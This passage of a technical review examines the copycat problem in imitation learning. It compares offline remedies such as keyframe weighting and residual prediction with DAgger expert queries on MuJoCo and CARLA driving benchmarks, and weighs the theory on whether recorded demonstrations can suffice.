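| HalfCheetah | 4 ± 5 | 615 ± 41 | 270 ± 168 | 96 ± 40 | 819 ± 96 | 914 ± 115 |
| Walker2d | 481 ± 40 | 614 ± 107 | 534 ± 99 | 594 ± 61 | 769 ± 97 | 800 ± 58 |

Keyframe weighting and residual prediction both beat the history policy on all three tasks. The differences between the two are within the spread across training runs, so these tests do not show which is better.

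The adversary did no better than the plain history policy on Hopper and worse on the other two tasks. It had done well when the input was joint positions. Wen and colleagues also tried keyframe weighting on that version of the tasks in 2021:

| Task, joint positions | History | Adversary | Keyframe weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 1086 | 641 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1250 | 1023 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1296 | 1460 |

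The adversary had the higher average on two of these three tasks, so its poor results with images probably come from the image input rather than the tasks. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation, because Wen and colleagues had invented the adversary a year earlier, and for the image tests they gave it a stronger network and retuned its weight for each task.

The comparison between residual prediction and the other methods is flawed because Chuang and colleagues seem to have trained only their own policies and reused the 2021 paper's results for the rest. For HalfCheetah and Walker2d, every average they list for the other methods is identical to the one in that paper, even though they state that each result comes from five training runs and the 2021 paper used three. They also trained for 120,000 steps instead of 300,000, with a different learning rate and early stopping. Some of residual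 prediction's advantage over the history policy could come from these settings.

Three further tasks do not show this overlap, because the 2021 paper did not include them. Residual prediction had the highest average on each:

| Task, images | History | Keyframe weighting | Residual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 746 ± 96 | 790 ± 85 | 860 ± 68 |
| Reacher | −81 ± 8 | −71 ± 5 | −62 ± 7 |
| Humanoid | 258 ± 3 | 294 ± 53 | 372 ± 20 |

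The gain on Humanoid is large compared with the spread, but the policy remains very weak next to the 2020 expert, which earned 4963.

### How far to trust the ranking

Each method's driving average covers 900 drives, or 450 in new weather, because three policies were each tested three times on 100 drives. But repeated tests of the same policy cannot show how much the result depends on the training run, and three runs are too few to measure variation as large as Codevilla and colleagues found. They trained their model 12 times with different random seeds and reported that success in dense traffic varied by 42%, or 38% when the image network started from pretrained weights, as it did in the later comparisons.

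Most of the evidence comes from the researchers who developed the methods. Chuan Wen and Yang Gao co-wrote the 2020 paper on the adversary, the 2021 paper on keyframe weighting and the 2022 papers on priming and residual prediction. One advantage of this overlap is that the people who tested the older methods knew them well. But each new method ranked first or close to first in its own paper, and nobody outside the group has repeated the full driving comparison.

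The driving model was already dated by 2022. Chuang and colleagues note that other systems did better in CARLA and say they aimed to reduce copying, not to achieve the best score. A better image network might make the remedies less useful, because recognizing traffic lights and pedestrians more reliably makes a good policy easier to learn, which reduces the advantage of copying.

Another limitation is that the expert is a program that reads exact positions from the simulator and reacts to the same situation in the same way every time, whereas human drivers hesitate, anticipate and disagree. None of these comparisons includes human demonstrations, a real vehicle or a physical robot.

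### Independent tests

Seo and colleagues ran the broadest test by another group when evaluating their kernel penalty. Keyframe weighting beat the plain history policy in only two of their nine settings. It scored 77.4 to the history policy's 63.2 in Walker2d with four observations, and 66.6 to 52.5 in lane following from camera images in CARLA. In the other seven settings, it scored between 0.5 and 15.8 points lower.

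The lane-following result is the more relevant of the two because the input was images. Seo and colleagues also kept the original weighting settings there, so the gain did not depend on new tuning. The other remedies ranked very differently from Chuang and colleagues' test:

| Policy | Lane-following score | Successes in dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| History | 52.5 | 34.1 |
| Adversary | 57.1 | 31.2 |
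| Keyframe weighting | 66.6 | 41.9 |
| Residual prediction | 25.3 | 52.0 |

Residual prediction gave the largest gain in dense traffic but came last in the lane-following task. The lane-following result does not refute the earlier one, because the task's small dataset and fixed image network put residual prediction at a disadvantage, but the gain in dense traffic still has no independent confirmation. Of these three remedies, only keyframe weighting clearly helped with camera images in both groups' driving tests.

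Seo and colleagues may not have tested keyframe weighting as its inventors intended. They describe keyframes as moments when the action is highly predictable from earlier actions, which is the opposite of the original definition. This may be a wording error, since giving predictable frames more weight should make copying worse, yet the method helped in lane following.

Lee's drone simulation is a second outside test. Like keyframe weighting, removing inputs and randomly hiding the drone's own state failed to stop the copying. The modified policies completed 11.1% to 15.6% of missions, while an earlier policy without the modifications completed 21.1%. All of these policies had also learned from expert queries, and Lee trained only one policy per recipe, so the results don't show how each remedy by itself affected the success rate.

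Work on newer driving benchmarks leaves most of the question open. *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a related method in CARLA that gives rare actions more weight. On one recorded route, the rarest action was the brief, strong acceleration after a traffic light turned green, so a rare action can sometimes mark a changepoint. But the method does not check whether earlier actions predict the current one, so its results do not test keyframe weighting.

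*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* criticizes earlier evaluations for using the original recordings, in which a car's future path depends heavily on its past. Its benchmark, based on recordings from Waymo's cars, keeps one second of driving history the same and changes the destination. The same past can then lead to a lane change, a turn or a straight path, so a planner that only extends its previous motion cannot be right every time. This tests for copying more directly than an ordinary success rate does. The learned planners in its simulator use imitation, reinforcement learning or both, but none uses the adversary, the kernel penalty, keyframe weighting or residual prediction.

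No published work appears to test these four remedies on Bench2Drive or CARLA Leaderboard 2.0, newer driving benchmarks with a much wider range of traffic situations than NoCrash. Dropout of a car's own state is better tested, but only in planners that do not use camera images.

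## Whether recorded demonstrations can be enough

The adversary, history dropout, keyframe weighting and residual prediction all use the same recordings as the plain history policy. The best of them failed in 48 of 100 drives in dense traffic. Researchers disagree about whether a better loss or network could prevent the remaining failures, or whether a policy must also train on histories like those its own actions produce.

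### How one wrong action leads to the next

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* attributes the failure to a loop between a policy's actions and its inputs. When a driving policy brakes by mistake, its next frames show the car slowing. If it has learned that a slowing car keeps braking, it brakes again. Ordinary recordings contain no examples of this loop.

The damage depends on the number of steps in the run, $T$. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of steps on which the policy's action differs from the expert's, and let $J$ be the total cost of a run. If $\epsilon$ is the error on the expert's recordings, the worst case is

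$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

because one early mistake can spoil every later step. If the policy has the same error rate in the situations that it reaches itself, the bound is much tighter:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward.

In the invented traffic-light recording, the copying rule is wrong on 1 of 300 frames. If the bounds apply to the number of wrong actions in a 300-frame rollout, the first allows an error on every frame, so it guarantees nothing, while the second would allow only one error. The copying rule makes 100 errors, because it keeps braking on every frame after the light turns green.

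De Haan and colleagues describe the fault as causal confusion. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* argues that the policies in their experiments could observe everything that influenced the expert, so with unlimited data from every situation, plain behavior cloning would recover the expert's behavior without any causal analysis. The paper instead attributes the fault to limited data and to networks that cannot represent what the expert does.

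Its own tests partly support this. On most of the standard control tasks it tried, a policy that saw the full state performed nearly as well as the expert after 25 demonstrations. Adding the previous action as an input usually made little difference. Average reward fell from 5349 to 4451 on Walker2d and from 3353 to 2919 on Ant, but both differences are well within the spread between runs.

### Three levels of difficulty

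The paper sorts imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited data in each.

| Regime | Can the policy match the expert exactly? | Does the expert visit every situation the policy reaches? | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not needed, since the policy makes no errors | Recordings |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Expert queries |

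In the Goldilocks regime, the important quantity is the density ratio $C$, the largest factor by which the policy visits any situation more often than the expert does. The performance gap between plain cloning and the expert can grow as $TCu\epsilon$. To remove the factor $C$, the paper proposes a family of algorithms called ALICE. One version runs the policy in a simulator, finds the situations it visits too often, gives more weight to the expert's recorded frames from those situations, and retrains without any new labels from the expert.

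In the traffic light example, a stationary car at a green light appears in 1 of the expert's 300 frames and in 100 of the copying policy's, so the ratio is 100. ALICE would give that frame far more weight, and keyframe weighting picks out the same frame without a simulator. The paper could not show that ALICE helps on standard benchmarks, because plain cloning already did nearly as well as the expert on them.

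Adding history can turn a Goldilocks problem into a hard one. Suppose the policy takes two frames as input and the expert's car moves as soon as the driver presses the throttle. The recording contains no pair of frames in which the light is green and the car is stationary in both, but the copying policy encounters 99 such pairs. The ratio is therefore infinite, and weighting can't help because the recording has no such pairs to weight.

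Even expert queries help less when the policy cannot easily undo its mistakes. If it can recover in $k$ steps, as a car stalled at a green light can by driving off, the cost with expert queries can grow as $kT\epsilon$. If recovery is impossible, as after a car hits a pedestrian, the cost can grow as $T^2\epsilon$ for every method.

### When a policy treats its own actions as evidence

The easy regime assumes that the policy sees whatever the expert's decisions depend on. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) examine the case where it does not. In their first example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of this expert learns, correctly, that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens. If the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and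 then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

The model has treated its own action as though an informed expert had chosen it. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the policy observes afterward. The mistaken and the correct beliefs are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

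The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the action as an intervention, which the policy chose without access to $\theta$. The correct belief leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, so the policy learns about $\theta$ from the effects of its action and not from the choice itself.

A gambling task shows how this produces repetition. One of five slot-machine arms pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with a probability of 0.6 and each of the others with a probability of 0.1. Suppose the policy pulls arm 3 at random and gets nothing. It should lower its estimate that arm 3 is best from 20% to about 8%. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the estimate instead rises to 33%, because the expert's apparent choice counts for more than the failure. With this mistake, each further failure on arm 3 doubles the estimated odds that it is the best arm rather than any particular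 other arm. In three sample runs of 20 pulls, a policy that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm twice, while a policy that treated its pulls as interventions ended up mostly on the best arm in all three.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) compared policies that used the two kinds of belief on a similar task, over a wide range of noise levels and with 2,000 pulls per run. The policy with the correct belief matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The policy with the mistaken belief matched the expert at some noise levels, but at others it repeated its first random choice forever and was right only one time in five. Small changes in noise could switch it from success to failure. In the slot-machine example, if payouts were misleading 5% of the time instead of 25%, a failed pull would lower the mistaken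 estimate to 7%, and the policy would move on.

These arguments apply to driving if the expert has information that the camera does not show. The CARLA expert does, because it can locate pedestrians hidden behind vans. In its recordings, braking on an apparently empty road is evidence of a hidden pedestrian. A policy trained on these recordings that brakes by mistake could then take its own braking as evidence of a pedestrian and stay stopped.

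Ortega and colleagues argue that more recordings would not solve this problem, even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of events. A recording that includes the policy's mistaken action probably comes from a situation where that action was right, so the expert's next action is the wrong one for the policy to copy. They propose asking the expert, who still knows the hidden fact, what it would do after the policy's own actions. This is an expert query, but their argument for it does not rely on distribution shift.

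Their conclusion has exceptions. If the observations reveal the hidden fact, the problem largely disappears. Recordings can also be enough when the designer knows how the hidden fact influences the expert and the environment, though few designers of camera-based policies could describe these influences in enough detail. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) presents an algorithm that uses such knowledge to determine whether imitation is possible when the expert and the learner observe different things, and finds a suitable policy if it is.

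### What the theory says about offline remedies

Swamy and colleagues criticize the adversary, keyframe weighting, priming and residual prediction. They write that interaction with the environment is necessary and sufficient to prevent the repetition, and that these remedies therefore lack strong guarantees and may not transfer from simulation to the real world.

The proof compares the policy's average reward per step with the expert's over a very long run. For a policy that learns from its own rollouts, the shortfall is at most its eventual error multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. For a policy that learns only from recordings, the bound is the sum of its errors over the whole run, including the early ones, because an early mistake can lead to wrong actions from then on.

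The guarantee for learning from rollouts assumes that the history eventually reveals the hidden fact, that the network can represent a policy that uses it, and that early mistakes are recoverable. It also allows any number of early mistakes if the policy improves later, which is reasonable when playing a slot machine but not when driving in traffic.

The claim that learning requires more than recorded demonstrations is too strong in general. Swamy and colleagues prove that learning from recordings fails on some problems, but in their own experiment it succeeds at some noise levels. They also did not test the remedies they criticize. Their robot simulations compare plain cloning with expert queries. In one, a running robot had to match a target speed that only the expert could see. Giving the cloned policy five steps of history lowered its reward, while the policy trained with expert queries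 showed no sharp decline.

The theory also suggests why a remedy that uses only recorded demonstrations might help. A policy with correct beliefs does not draw the same conclusions from its own actions as it would from an expert's. Using an adversary or kernel penalty to remove information about past actions has a similar effect, although it does not teach the policy how to interpret the consequences of its mistakes.

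### What expert queries achieved

The standard way to use expert queries is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. The designer trains a policy on the demonstrations and runs it. The expert then labels each situation the policy reached with the action it would have taken there. The designer adds these labeled situations to the dataset, retrains the policy and repeats.

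In 2020, Wen and colleagues compared DAgger with their full offline method, which combines the adversary and the information bottleneck. The policies received joint positions, and the table gives their average reward.

| Task | Offline method | DAgger, 100 queries | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2150 | 2090 | 2240 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 1086 | 978 | 1120 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 671 | 688 (100,000 queries) | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4963 |
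| Reacher | −54 | −52 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 1296 | 701 | 2170 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | 1250 | 1080 | 1270 | 1336 |

On Walker2d, DAgger with 1,000 queries closed 86% of the gap between the history policy and the expert, while the offline method closed 38%. On Reacher, the figures were 91% and 19%. These results are the best evidence that an offline remedy can leave a large, fixable fault in place. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the offline method did about as well as DAgger with 1,000 queries. On Humanoid, the policy remained far below the expert even after 500,000 queries, so lack of experience with its own histories cannot be the policy's only problem there.

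Interacting with the environment does not always help. De Haan and colleagues' method also uses interaction, to choose among many possible causal explanations of the expert's behavior. With 100 interactions, it scored below the plain history policy on all four tasks where Wen and colleagues could run it.

Queries helped less when policies used images. Wen and colleagues reported in 2021 that DAgger with 1,000 queries earned rewards of 1034 on Hopper, 822 on HalfCheetah and 699 on Walker2d, compared with 951, 819 and 769 for keyframe weighting. They described DAgger as slightly better on all three tasks, but by their figures it was worse on Walker2d. Its Walker2d reward fell from 2170 with joint positions to 699 with images, which suggests that extracting the robot's state from images was a larger obstacle than distribution shift.

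DAgger did worse than the best offline remedy in CARLA, with 120,000 queries in Wen and colleagues' 2021 study and 150,000 in Chuang and colleagues' 2022 study. The table shows outcomes per 100 drives in dense traffic. Each 2021 timeout figure is 100 minus the successes and collisions.

| Test | Policy | Successes | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, speed given | History | 33.0 | 52.1 | 14.9 |
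| | DAgger | 35.2 | 60.0 | 4.8 |
| | Keyframe weighting | 43.4 | 42.6 | 14.0 |
| 2021, no speed | History | 25.7 | 60.9 | 13.4 |
| | DAgger | 28.3 | 62.7 | 9.0 |
| | Keyframe weighting | 36.8 | 45.3 | 17.9 |
| 2022, no speed | History | 34.1 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| | DAgger | 42.7 | 35.0 | 23.0 |
| | Residual prediction | 52.0 | 25.0 | 23.3 |

DAgger reduced timeouts in all three tests but never reduced collisions, which roughly fits the feedback argument. When a car stalls, the expert can label many frames in which the history shows a stationary car and the correct action is to press the throttle. A collision ends the drive, so the expert can label only the few frames before impact. The DAgger policy also drove faster in 2021, averaging 18.5 kilometres per hour compared with 11.8 for the history policy, which gave it more chances to crash.

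### Why so many queries gained so little

The driving queries were a small part of the training data. CARLA100 has about 3.6 million frames, so if each query labelled one frame and all frames had equal weight, the queries made up 3% to 4% of the total. Keyframe weighting, by contrast, gave changepoints 36% of the total weight. Neither paper reports results with more queries or with extra weight on them.

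The CARLA100 recordings already contained some of what DAgger provides. The researchers who collected them disturbed 10% of the expert's actions, so the expert had to correct movements it had not chosen. Wen and colleagues describe this noise injection as an offline counterpart of DAgger. It also partly answers Ortega and colleagues' objection, since the recordings show how an expert who knows the hidden facts responds to an action it did not choose. However, brief random disturbances do not reproduce a policy's own mistakes, such as waiting through an entire green light.

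Calling the driving remedies "offline" is somewhat misleading. They used no new labels during training, but they learned from recordings prepared with noise injection to reduce distribution shift. Their results may not carry over to ordinary recordings of human drivers.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that distribution shift is greater in dense traffic because dense traffic differs more from the recordings. DAgger increased successful drives by 8.6 in dense traffic and by only 2.6 in regular traffic. Both gains are small relative to the variation between training runs, so the comparison only weakly supports their suggestion.

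Some of the expert's labels may also be impossible to learn. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian the camera didn't capture, more labels won't give the policy the information it needs to predict the braking. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* warns that hiding too much from the policy can make a task unsolvable even with DAgger.

Queries do not always stop a policy from copying its previous action either. Lee's drone policy completed some missions after one round of queries, but a later version still copied its last command after three rounds.

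Answers to expert queries are also hard to get from people. A program can label 150,000 frames automatically, but a human driver would have to judge the right steering and braking for a car that is not responding to their control.

### What longer action chunks change

Mark and colleagues examined how well a policy's internal features encode its progress. In their password simulation, they trained a classifier to predict the number of buttons pressed so far from those features, then compared the classifier's errors on expert recordings with its errors on the policy's own rollouts.

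When policies predicted chunks of 10 future actions, the classifier's error was 7.2 times as high on rollouts as on expert recordings, compared with 2.9 times for chunks of 50. Both kinds of policy represented the number well on expert recordings, so a test on held-out demonstrations would have missed most of the difference between them.

Longer chunks also improved performance. Mark and colleagues had a policy predict 50 actions but carry out only 10 before planning again, so that any gain would not come from consulting its history less often. It still did much better than one trained to predict 10. Shorter chunks had little effect on a policy that received the true task state, so chunk length matters mainly when the policy has to work out that state from its history.

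This is likely because the previous action is little help in predicting what the robot should do many steps later. To predict which button the robot will approach next, the policy has to know how many it has already pressed.

Chunks should help less when an outside event causes the change. Suppose the policy for the car at the traffic light predicts 50 actions at every frame. While the light is red, neither the copying rule nor a policy that responds to the light can predict the change, so both make the same errors through frame 200. At frame 201, copying gets all 50 actions wrong, but it is right again from the next frame. Copying therefore makes 50 extra errors in 15,000 predictions, or 1 in 300, which is the same disadvantage it had when predicting one action at a time.

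### Whether coverage is the bottleneck

The policy did worse when its image encoder was trained to output the number of buttons pressed, and the encoder's accuracy on rollouts fell from 86% to 18%. This training should have solved the policy's problem if the cause were a failure to extract the right information. Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is coverage, meaning how many of the histories a policy might encounter appear in its training data, rather than the network or the training objective.

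The experiment does not support the second half of that conclusion. Both policies learned from the same demonstrations, so coverage was identical, yet changing the objective changed rollout accuracy by 68 percentage points. Chunk length also had a large effect with no change in coverage. The experiment tested only one extra objective on one task, and the harm from that objective does not rule out that another would help.

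Their data experiment, in which plain history caught up with the keyframe method on Mug Replacement, is also ambiguous. Several operators with different strategies and levels of skill recorded the mug demonstrations, so a larger dataset was probably also more varied, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of variety.

Hidden information may explain why more data helps in some tasks and not in others. In Mug Replacement, the robot's cameras recorded which mug started where, so the history contains what the operator knew. In CARLA, the expert knows things the camera never showed, and Codevilla and colleagues found that inertia failures became more common as they added data. This fits Ortega and colleagues' argument, but the evidence is weak because the two tasks differ in so many ways.

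Researchers who favor offline remedies reply that their methods work. Residual prediction produced more successful drives without new recordings, and keyframe weighting brought the policy's actions in rollouts closer to the expert's. A policy that makes fewer mistakes at changepoints also reaches fewer unfamiliar situations, so a better loss can reduce distribution shift.

The coverage argument is compatible with these gains. When recordings cover few histories, many policies fit them about equally well and differ mainly on histories the recordings lack. The loss, the network and the chunk length influence which of these policies training finds. An offline remedy can therefore lead training to a better policy, but no one can confirm this from the recordings alone, which may be why the same remedy helps on one task and fails on another.

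A direct test would add the same number of frames to a dataset in three forms: ordinary demonstrations, demonstrations with injected disturbances, and the policy's rollouts with the expert's labels. Researchers would then train a plain history policy and a residual-prediction policy on each resulting dataset. If limited coverage is the main problem, the labelled rollouts should help far more than ordinary demonstrations, and residual prediction should add little when the training data includes those rollouts.
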